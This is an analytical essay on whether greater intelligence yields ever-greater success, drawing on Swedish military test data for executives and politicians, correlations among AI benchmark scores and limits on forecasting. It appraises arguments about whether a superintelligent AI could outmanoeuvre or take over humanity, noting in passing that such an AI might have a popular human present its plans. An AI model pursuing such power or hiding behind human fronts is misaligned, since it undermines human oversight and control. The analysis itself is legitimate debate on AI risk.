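Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980. The army's cognitive test covered problem solving and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension, and the army converted the results to a scale from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed every man who scored at least 5 and rated his leadership potential from 1 to 9. The average was 5.1 on the first scale and 5.3 on the second. In 2011, the averages in some prominent occupations were:

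| Occupation | Cognitive score | SDs above the average man | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.68 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.58 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.58 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.84 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
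| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.21 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.89 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 530 |

The heads of the largest firms in the table averaged 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 113. Doctors averaged about 118 and earned a third as much.

More able men do tend to rise further in Swedish politics. Over the six elections from 1991 to 2010, men who stood for a local council and lost averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Family advantage can't explain all of this, because councillors also outscored their own brothers, by 70 percent as much as they outscored the general population.

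*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army records to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. It covered cognitive ability, height and "noncognitive ability", which is the psychologists' rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of the largest firms, those with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), was in the top 17 percent of men for cognitive ability, the top 8 percent for noncognitive ability and the top 26 percent for height.

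These men stood out more on the three traits combined than on any one of them. Adams and colleagues weighted each trait by how well it predicted who became a chief executive, which gave noncognitive ability 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. On this combined measure, the median head of a large firm was in the top 5 percent. The combined ranking differed most from the single-trait rankings among the lower-scoring heads. A quarter of large-firm heads were outside the top 30 percent for cognitive ability, and a quarter were outside the top 25 percent for noncognitive ability, but three-quarters were in the top 13 percent on the combined measure, which means many who were unremarkable on one trait must have been strong on another.

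Even so, more than 60,000 men had a better combination of the traits the army measured than the median head of a large firm. He differed from them mostly in things the army didn't measure, such as experience, connections or luck.

### From leaders' scores to AI

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman used the Swedish scores to argue that a very intelligent AI would not necessarily outmanoeuvre humanity. They accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information, and that leadership takes more than IQ tests measure. But they expect fast information processing to be AI's main advantage, and they treat IQ as the closest human equivalent. If this skill were the key to running companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about 3 SDs above average. Swedish leaders don't, and they take this as a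 sign that the skill brings diminishing returns in jobs that depend on long-range decisions.

The army's scale could not have shown an average of +3 SD, because everyone more than 1.75 SDs above the mean gets a 9. Even a group drawn entirely from the top 0.1 percent would average 9, or about +2 SD. But the leaders' averages are far below 9, so this limit hardly weakens the inference.

The comparison with doctors is harder to interpret. Barak and Edelman count medicine and law as work with a medium planning horizon, and point out that people in these jobs score higher than chief executives and politicians. But doctors must first get into medical school, which depends heavily on school marks, and marks depend heavily on the kind of ability the army tested. Chief executives don't have to pass a similar selection. Doctors' higher scores may therefore be due as much to how medical schools choose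 students as to how much intelligence each job can use.

The inference also depends on how important a trait must be to count as "key". Intelligence could be one of the most useful traits a leader can have even if leaders rarely come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers.

### How other traits lower the average

Suppose every adult has a total score for success in business, made up of everything that helps someone reach the top, including intelligence, drive, health, contacts and luck. The people with the highest totals become chief executives. If intelligence and success jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, then

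average intelligence of the leaders = r × average success of the leaders

with both averages in SDs above the mean. The leaders are less extreme in intelligence than in success for the same reason as in Lewis's toy model of wealth: firms mostly find their best candidates among the far larger number of people who are fairly intelligent and also strong in other ways.

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) gives a reasonable value for r. It pooled 151 samples from 96 sources and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for restriction of range. The correlation was about the same whether researchers measured leadership objectively or by people's opinions. It was higher when they measured intelligence by impressions instead of a written test, perhaps because people who lead tend to be seen as clever.

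Suppose intelligence and success correlate at r = 0.25, with no diminishing returns. Leaders in the top 0.1 percent for success average +3.37 SD on success, so they should average 0.25 × 3.37 = +0.84 SD on intelligence. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same average intelligence for the heads of large firms.

The exact match is partly luck, because 0.1 percent is too large a share. Dal Bó and colleagues counted 1,470 heads of firms with at least 250 employees in a country with about 7 million adults, or about 0.02 percent. People selected that strictly would average +3.78 SD for success. With r = 0.25, their average intelligence would be +0.94 SD, a little higher than the real figure, which fits an r of 0.22. (Comparing them only with other men would raise r to about 0.23.) Both values are within the range that Judge and colleagues reported.

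For leaders to average +3 SD on an unlimited test, r would have to be about 0.8. Intelligence would then account for more than 60 percent of the variation in success, and all other traits, upbringing and luck would account for the rest. Barak and Edelman's inference rules that out, but it doesn't rule out much weaker claims that still give intelligence a large role. If r were 0.5, as high as the correlation between many pairs of mental tests, only about a tenth of the heads of Sweden's largest firms would come from the top 0.1 percent in intelligence.

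The data from Adams and colleagues allow the same calculation at four levels of selection. The table takes the size of a man's firm as a measure of his success:

| Chief executives of firms with assets of | Number of men | Share of all men | Average success, in SDs | Average cognitive score, in SDs | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million kronor (and at least five employees) | 26,023 | 2.1% | 2.41 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
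| More than 100 million kronor | 4,086 | 0.32% | 3.02 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| More than 1 billion kronor | 820 | 0.065% | 3.49 | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| More than 10 billion kronor | 148 | 0.012% | 3.92 | 1.04 | 0.27 |

The figures in the last column rise. They would fall if intelligence stopped helping at some point, because the most successful men would then be less intelligent than a constant r predicts. Family firms probably explain part of the rise, because they are more common among small companies, and founders and heirs score lower than chief executives of other firms.

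This test is weaker than it looks, because few men have IQs above 120 and the averages depend mostly on the rest. Even if extra intelligence brought no benefit above that point, the implied r would fall by only about a tenth between the first row and the last.

### Sorting the men by ability instead

As with the Swedish wage plateau, a better test is to start from ability and ask how likely men at each level were to run a large firm. According to Adams and colleagues, half of the large-firm heads came from the top 17 percent of men for cognitive ability, a quarter from the top 7.5 percent and a tenth from the top 2.7 percent. Men in those groups were therefore about 2.9, 3.3 and 3.7 times as likely as the average man to run a large firm. The chance keeps rising with ability, though the army's nine-point scale doesn't distinguish between men within the top 4 percent or so.

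The pattern is different for small companies, those with assets below 100 million kronor. Men in the top third for cognitive ability were about 1.5 times as likely as average to run one, and men in the top 7 percent were no more likely than that. Extra ability might not help anyone run a small company. But the ablest men also had options that paid more on average, including medicine and running larger companies. If they turned down small companies for those jobs, the lack of a further increase is weak evidence about how well they would have run small ones.

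The large-firm heads don't fit the bell curve perfectly either. With r = 0.27, about 18 percent of them should have come from the top 2.7 percent of men, but only 10 percent did. About 12 percent should have come from roughly the lower half of the population, but only 5 percent did. Their scores are bunched more closely around their average than the simple model predicts.

Some of this may be chance, as there were only 148 such men. The shortage of low scorers probably owes much to university degrees, which about 86 percent of large-firm heads had, compared with 26 percent of all men. The shortage of very high scorers is the best sign of flattening in these data, but it could also arise if brilliant people are more drawn to science or medicine than to management. Adams and colleagues doubted that preferences explain everything, because a third of the men with a better combination of traits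 than the median large-firm head were already in corporate management.

Pay gives a finer measure of how well chief executives do. Among those of the same height and noncognitive ability, a man who scored 1 SD higher on the cognitive test earned about 13 percent more. To test whether too much intelligence is a handicap, Adams and colleagues split the top 4 percent of scorers into four groups. A straight line still fitted the relationship between ability and the logarithm of pay well, which means that each step in ability raised pay by the same percentage, and so by more kronor than the step before. The comparison probably understates the benefit of ability because, as with ranked chess players, all these men had already succeeded, so the less intelligent ones tended to have other strengths.

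Ability still explains little of the difference in pay among chief executives, since all three traits together account for about 9 percent of it. A benefit can continue to the top of the scale and still be small compared with everything else that affects a career.

### Managers who are too clever for their colleagues

The best evidence that high intelligence can hurt a leader comes from *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017), which studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and their subordinates, peers and superiors rated how they led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The analysis controlled for the managers' personality, sex and age, and for differences between companies and countries.

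Antonakis and colleagues expected a peak because of a theory Simonton published in 1985. In its simplest version, a leader's influence depends on the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader. That share is 50 percent for a leader of average intelligence, 84 percent for one 1 SD above average and 98 percent for one 2 SDs above. Each additional SD adds less influence than the one before, but influence never falls.

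Simonton then added two complications. People can't follow someone who is more than about 1 SD more intelligent than they are, so only those within that distance below the leader count as followers. And anyone more intelligent than the leader may criticise the leader's ideas. If the leader is x SDs above the group's average, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, influence becomes

influence = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

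The first bracket is the share of the group who can follow the leader, and the second is the share who can criticise. The difference is greatest at x = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2 SDs above the group's average. A leader who scores lower has too many critics, and one who scores higher loses too many followers.

In the final version, groups can have different average IQs. The managers' subordinates probably had an average IQ of about 106, so the best IQ for a manager should be about 18 points higher, at 124. The peak near 120 was close enough to this prediction that chance could explain the difference.

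The agreement is impressive for a theory that was over thirty years old, but it concerns other people's opinions of managers. Nobody measured whether the cleverest managers' teams did worse work. Opinions and results can differ, as Antonakis and colleagues illustrate with US presidents. The more brilliant presidents were rated as performing better in office, but the brightest had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

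The theory also assumes that leaders can't solve the problem by explaining themselves more simply, because some people would find this condescending and others unsophisticated. If a leader could simplify without causing offence, the limit on who can follow would disappear. Influence would then level off as intelligence rises, as in the simplest version, but would not decline. The peak also depends on the group, and would be higher for someone who leads engineers than for someone who leads an average team, so 120 isn't a general limit on useful intelligence.

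The pay of Swedish chief executives shows no such peak, perhaps because boards care more about profits than about whether colleagues find a manager easy to follow. But being much cleverer than the people they lead may well hurt leaders who need votes or willing followers. This would matter for an AI that had to win people over openly, but less for one that could have a popular human present its plans.

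### Would firms pay for smarter chief executives?

In a footnote, Barak and Edelman consider the objection that companies might all do better with smarter chief executives but are choosing badly. They find this implausible, given how much companies pay for the job. If smarter chief executives brought higher profits, firms that spend millions on the position would already be competing to hire them.

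The Swedish data give this argument some support. Intelligent managers are plentiful. For every head of a large firm, more than 100 men in lower management jobs had a better combination of traits than the median large-firm head. Large-firm heads earned about twelve times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues could attribute only about a tenth of that premium to the three traits. If firms badly wanted intelligence, they could have hired heads with much more of it for much less money.

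There is also little sign that more intelligent executives run firms better. Adams and colleagues followed 1,683 executives who had moved between companies, to see what changed when each one arrived. The three traits explained almost none of the differences in how the executives ran their firms. Higher cognitive ability went with more debt, more acquisitions and slightly lower operating profits. They suggested that struggling firms may hire abler people, in which case intelligence need not have caused the lower profits. They also tested 18 relationships, of which about one would look significant by chance alone.

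However, a firm that already picks the best available chief executive could still benefit if that person were more intelligent. A family might choose a three-bedroom house over a five-bedroom one because it is closer to work and has a better roof, but they could still have use for a fourth bedroom. Similarly, a board picks the best candidate overall, and the brightest candidate usually isn't the best in every other way. The footnote is a good argument against the idea that firms overlook intelligence, but it can't show that a chief executive would be no better at the job if they became more intelligent and kept all their other strengths.

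Boards also have very few extremely high scorers to choose from. We would expect only about 40 of the 1.3 million men in the study to have a true score 4 SDs above average. With r = 0.27, such a man would be around 30 times as likely as the average man to run one of the largest firms, but his chance would still be only about 0.35 percent. The expected number among the 148 large-firm heads is therefore about 0.14. We can't learn from the market for chief executives what happens when firms hire people that able, because firms almost never get the chance.

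### Six standard deviations above average

Even if intelligence helps at every level, the human correlations don't show that a mind far beyond the human range would easily rise to the top. Suppose the correlation r between intelligence and success is entirely causal and the relationship stays linear at every level. With r = 0.25, a person 6 SDs above average in intelligence, which is about one in a billion, and average in everything else would be 1.5 SDs above average in success. That would put them in about the top 7 percent, which is enough for a comfortable career but far from enough to run a country. With r = 0.5, the same person would be 3 SDs above average, in the top 0.13 percent.

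Running one of Sweden's largest firms takes about +3.7 SD. If everything else about them varied as it does in the population, someone at +6 SD in intelligence would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching that position if r = 0.25, and about a 20 percent chance if r = 0.5. The first figure is about 100 times the average man's chance, but it still means that 99 out of 100 such people would not reach the position.

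These estimates could be too high. Part of the correlation between intelligence and success may come from things that influence both, such as health and upbringing. Comparing brothers removes some of these influences. Adams and colleagues found that when brothers had the same level and type of education, height and noncognitive ability, the one who scored 1 SD higher earned about 7 percent more. That suggests a real effect on ordinary earnings, but brothers can still differ in motivation or health. The benefits may also flatten above the range studied so far, for instance because distant events are too unpredictable for even a very able planner. Barak and Edelman point out that a powerful AI with its own long-term plans would compete with people who also have AI tools, so its lead over them could be much smaller than its lead over an unaided person.

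The estimates could also be far too low. A correlation depends on how much people vary, and MIRI argued that humans vary little in intelligence. A researcher who measured intelligence and social rank among chimpanzees might also find a correlation of 0.25, but extrapolating from it to human intelligence would not have predicted cities or rifles.

The calculation also raises only intelligence, but developers could improve other traits. Suppose success depends on four independent traits, each correlated with it at 0.25. Raising one by 6 SDs adds 1.5 SDs of success, but raising all four by that much adds 6 SDs. A system that was also more persistent than any person, and that could run as many copies at once, would have advantages that the army's cognitive test did not measure.

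Barak and Edelman give a reason to doubt that AI could repeat the leap from ape to human. Above a low threshold of complexity, any computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold, and that since the invention of language, what people achieve together has depended less on individual intelligence than on shared knowledge and resources. On this view, a more intelligent individual would not differ from humans in kind, the way humans differ from chimpanzees.

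But the theorem about computers doesn't account for how long the work takes. Two computers may both be able to find the best move in a chess position, but one that needs a century to do it will lose on time. If resources matter more than individual brilliance, the outcome also depends on who controls them, which can't be determined from test scores.

The last problem with extrapolating in either direction is the scale itself. IQ scores rank people relative to one another, and no researcher has established what +6 SD would mean for an AI, or how much more a system at that level could do than one at +5. There is therefore no agreed way to decide how far to extend the straight line from the Swedish data.

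## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

The Swedish correlations describe people. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, we can predict one from the other for a person picked at random, because people grow up and learn in broadly similar ways. AI systems, unlike people, are designed, so they aren't random draws from a population. A company decides what to train a model on, tests it, and trains it further where it did badly. Among cars, speed and comfort go together because expensive cars usually have both, but a manufacturer can still build a slow car that is very comfortable.

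*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes several ways AI models differ from the people in a psychologist's sample. Developers release models in sequence and design each one to improve on earlier ones. The models learn from overlapping internet text. Developers also know many of the tests in advance and work to raise the models' scores on them. Any of these differences could make scores on different tests rise together, even if no single ability produces them.

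### From scores to a common factor

AI researchers measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they give to many models. To look for a general factor, they arrange the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component.

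In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks across 96 entries from a public leaderboard in July 2026, some of them the same model at different effort settings. The first component accounted for 79 percent of the variance, or 9.53 out of a total of 12. It would have accounted for only about 1 if the benchmarks were unrelated, and all 12 if they were perfectly correlated.

Random numbers contain some patterns by chance, so researchers compare each component with those from random grids of the same size. Only 5 percent of random grids had a first component above 1.79, so Zhu's 9.53 is far too large to be an accident. Zhu's second component was 0.91, and random grids often produce a larger one, so Zhu kept only one factor.

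Most other studies also find one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose results Krakauer summarises, tested 591 models and found a factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In people, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

Some researchers have found more factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models, according to Zhu, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight among 60. Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for when to stop counting factors, since Maimon and colleagues used one that allows more factors than Zhu's. The choice of tests also matters. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover human intelligence, and that AI may need a different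 set.

### One number for each model

The best-known attempt to summarise AI ability in one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

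C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all three together from the grid of scores, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

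The formula assigns each model a single capability, so the index's existence is no evidence that a single capability exists. The evidence is how well the formula fits, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores it accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, say in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number can't fully capture what a model can do.

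Zhu tested whether reducing a model's scores to a single number loses useful information. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The three factors' advantage was too consistent to be noise, but the average did better under a different family of prediction methods. For most purposes, a model's average score is a good guide to how it will compare with other models on a new, similar test.

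### Old, weak models inflate the correlations

Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 2 to 12 because older children are taller and know more words, but the correlation nearly disappears among children of the same age. A sample of AI models released over several years has the same problem. Suppose two abilities are uncorrelated among models released at the same time, but both improve from year to year, and the standard deviation due to release date is twice the standard deviation among models released at the same time. The two abilities would correlate at 0.8 across the whole sample. If they correlated at 0.5 among models released at the same time, the whole-sample correlation would be 0.9.

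Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But some of the benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Including such a wide range of models inflates the correlations, which is restriction of range in reverse, and Epoch warns about it.

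One way to remove the effect of release date is to predict each model's score from it and analyse only what is left over. Krakauer did this for 19 models that had taken the same five tests of general knowledge, arithmetic, advanced maths, coding and science. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests stayed positive. Zhu made the same adjustment but measured the first factor's share of only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. With so few models, though, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Models that beat the score predicted from their release date on one test therefore still tend to do so on others.

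Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among seven from April to September 2024. This looks like an AI version of Spearman's law, but each group has only seven models. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent, which left less room for the models to differ, and this restriction of range may explain some of the fall.

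Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities is even weaker. After he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign that progress in one ability comes partly at the expense of another. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, even if the remainders are random.

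### Different leaders on different tests

Even with a strong general factor, different models can lead on different tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is ahead of Anthropic's Claude models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2 percent with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent, according to OpenAI's own table.

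We would expect this from the correlations reported so far. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. In Gwern's simulation, when two rankings of ten contestants correlated at about 0.78, the same contestant topped both only about half the time. The leading models are also closer together than models in general, so small differences in emphasis can decide which is first.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 leading models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores correlated at 0.72. The five best coding models scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on coding, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves, who may have tested their models in different ways.

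Some of the differences vary by company. On average, Google's models did about 5 points better on science than Amin would have predicted from their coding scores, and Anthropic's did about 7 points worse. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that several Claude models did better on coding, and worse on a test that involves images, than their index predicted.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, examines what the general factor leaves out. The first component of its data, general capability, accounted for about half the variance. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models.

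Epoch used this result to distinguish two explanations for why scores might rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, there is one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce nearly the same grid of scores. Epoch took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect.

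The same question about g in people has been unresolved for a century. If the deep explanation is right, an AI system that becomes extremely good at maths and programming will also improve at skills nobody trained it in, perhaps including negotiation or military planning. If the contingent explanation is right, it will improve only where someone has paid for the training, and skills that are hard to practise or mark will fall behind. Epoch suggested giving models an unusual test that had not leaked into their training data, to see whether the scores still followed the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tests are unusual.

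### Rising together without being level

Two abilities can correlate perfectly across AI systems even if every system is much better at one than the other. Suppose each new model improves by the same amount in science and in visual puzzles, but every model is 3 SDs better at science by human standards. The two scores would correlate perfectly across models, and one factor would account for all the variation. Factor studies can't detect the gap between the abilities because they rescale each test's scores to an average of 0, which removes the information about which abilities are high and which are low. To find out how uneven AI systems are, we have to compare them with people.

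Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025. According to Krakauer, they defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based the definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Testing a system on each broad ability separately reveals weaknesses that an average would hide.

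In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to Epoch's data on current models. A single scale could not fit both people and models. Most people get nearly full marks on certain visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. The Policy Lab therefore estimated four abilities for each model and each group of people. These estimates predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did.

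In late August 2026, the best models were probably above every human group on scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 94.6 percent and experts in the subject 81.2 percent. On long computer tasks, the best models were about level with skilled people who weren't specialists. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. (The fourth ability covers older question-answering tests that nobody has given to the newest models, so it can't support a comparison.)

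These estimates are rough. Only 6 percent of the grid contained a score, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person on puzzles. The analysis also built in an expectation that each new release would improve on the one before, so it can't be independent evidence that abilities rise together. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, whose lead on ARC-AGI-3 is in the area where models had been weakest.

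Some philosophers expect AI to stay uneven however far it advances. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places every intelligent being on one scale. On that model, AI climbs from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. On their nonlinear model, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so equally reasonable formulas would give the same system very different intelligence scores.

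Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will confidently mislabel it. Other researchers found that these programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence. They conclude that we can infer little about a system's general ability from either a foolish mistake on one task or a high score on an IQ test.

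They also think a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything is much less likely than a system with both superhuman strengths and serious weaknesses. Their argument about weighting doesn't support this prediction, because the choice of weights matters only when each side is better at something. A system that is better than a person at every task comes out ahead under any weighting.

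Their other argument is that AI systems work so differently from brains that people will probably keep some advantages. This is a good reason to expect AI abilities to be uneven, but we can't infer from it how uneven they will be. Some of the weaknesses they mention, such as trouble with counting, come from a discussion of chatbots from the same generation as Llama 2, which scored lowest of the 19 models in Krakauer's analysis. AI abilities may remain uneven even as the weakest of them surpass those of most people.

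### Ten abilities at an average of +6 SD

Suppose a system's ten main abilities average 6 SDs above the human mean, and scatter around that average in a bell curve. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 SDs below the middle. So

expected level of the weakest ability = average lead − 1.54 × scatter

where scatter is the SD of the system's own abilities around their average.

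| Scatter | Expected level of the weakest ability | People above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | +4.5 SD | 1 in 250,000 |
| 2 SDs | +2.9 SD | 1 in 570 |
| 3 SDs | +1.4 SD | 1 in 12 |
| 4 SDs | −0.2 SD | More than half |

In the first row, the system's worst ability would still be extraordinary in a person. In the last row, the average is just as high, but an ordinary person would have about an even chance of beating the system at its worst ability. If human abilities correlate at 0.5, one person's abilities typically have a scatter of about 0.7 SD. A system with a scatter of 1 would therefore be about 1.4 times as uneven as a typical person, and one with a scatter of 4 would be nearly six times as uneven.

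Tail independence is a pattern across a population, so it doesn't determine which row applies to a single system. In this example, it limits how broadly any one person could rival the system. The best of eight billion people at any single ability would be at about +6.4 SD, so human champions would beat even the system in the first row in most of the ten abilities, but they would nearly all be different people. With correlations of 0.5, the best all-rounder alive would average about +4.8 SD, well below the system's +6.

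The argument from a vast number of goals is right that a system with more abilities is more likely to have a weak one. With 1,000 abilities instead of ten and a scatter of 1, the weakest would be expected at about +2.8 SD, a level that about one person in 350 exceeds. At that scatter, the system would need more than 500 million separate abilities for the weakest to be expected to fall to the human average. With a scatter of 4, it would need only ten.

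Whether an AI's weakest abilities keep up with its average depends on whether the scatter among its abilities grows with its average lead over people. If the scatter stays the same, the weakest ability rises as fast as the average. If it stays at about 65 percent of the lead, the weakest of ten abilities never passes the human average, however high the AI's average goes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its method scales every subject to improve at the same overall pace, so Epoch's separate indices for maths and software can't settle this. The Policy Lab's forecasts suggest that the weak areas are catching up with people. If recent trends continue, the best models will reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027 and pass the best human performers by mid-2028. A minority of runs place the human groups at different levels, which moves these dates by months to years.

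The example also makes distances between abilities look more measurable than they are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that AI tests share this problem with IQ scores. We can often tell whether a system is better than nearly all people at some task, but not whether it is 7 or 9 standard deviations above average, because there are no people at those levels to compare it with.

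Real weaknesses may not follow a bell curve either. If nine abilities were at about +6.7 SD and the tenth were at the human average, the average would still be about +6 and the scatter about 2. The table would predict a weakest ability near +2.9 SD, which is far too high. A gap like this could arise if developers had no good training data for one skill, or no way to grade it. Existing benchmarks wouldn't reveal the gap unless one of them tested that skill.

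## Is there a ceiling on what more ability can do?

Tail independence does not imply a ceiling, because the best performers at different tasks would still be different people even if every ability could rise forever. Evidence that performance on a task has a limit has to come from the nature of the task.

Some tasks clearly have a ceiling. Noughts and crosses is simple enough for people to play perfectly. Two careful players always draw, so even a superhuman player can't do better than a draw against a careful ten-year-old. The ceiling is also low in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who picks every move by rolling a die. Nobody can predict the next roll, so any player will win about a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third.

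A limit alone doesn't justify scepticism about AI, though, because a machine could still far outperform people if the limit is far above anything they have achieved.

### Forecasts and experiments

The best-understood limit on prediction comes from chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present keeps doubling at roughly regular intervals, so

length of useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / error today)

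If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's atmosphere ten times as precisely extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. By this arithmetic, greater precision could extend the forecast indefinitely, with diminishing returns. But quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement, so beyond some date no mind could forecast the weather in detail.

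Experiments take time, which limits how fast research can go. If a project spends 80 percent of its time on experiments and 20 percent on thinking, instant thinking would make it only 1.25 times as fast. A character in Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a parable about superintelligence, makes this argument, and another character replies that better thinking can also replace experiments. Biologists once had to make a protein and X-ray it to learn its shape, but the AI program AlphaFold 3 predicts it from the genetic sequence. If the project in the example needed only half as many experiments, instant thinking would make it 2.5 times as fast. Experiments would still limit its speed, but the limit would depend partly on the skill of whoever plans them.

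### The horizon argument

Barak and Edelman's inference from Swedish leaders' test scores was part of a broader argument about planning. They expect an AI's advantage over people to shrink as it plans further ahead.

Barak and Edelman's reason is that a forecast's error grows the further ahead it looks, until it is as large as the error of a simple rule, such as assuming an average year. Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone who applies the rule. Brilliance also adds little when predicting very near events, because simple rules already get them nearly right. They cite Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions between these extremes, where effort helps most.

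As a simplified example, suppose the task is to predict how far the temperature on a future day will be above or below normal for the season. One simple rule is to predict the same departure from normal as today's, and another is to always predict a normal day. A skilled forecaster knows how strongly today's temperature correlates with the later one, and multiplies today's departure by that correlation. The table gives each method's average squared error, scaled so that always predicting a normal day has an error of 1. The last column compares the skilled forecaster with the better of the two rules.

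| Day to predict | Correlation with today | "Same as today" | "A normal day" | Skilled forecaster | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very near | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.0975 | 0.0025 |
| Near | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.7500 | 0.2500 |
| Far | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
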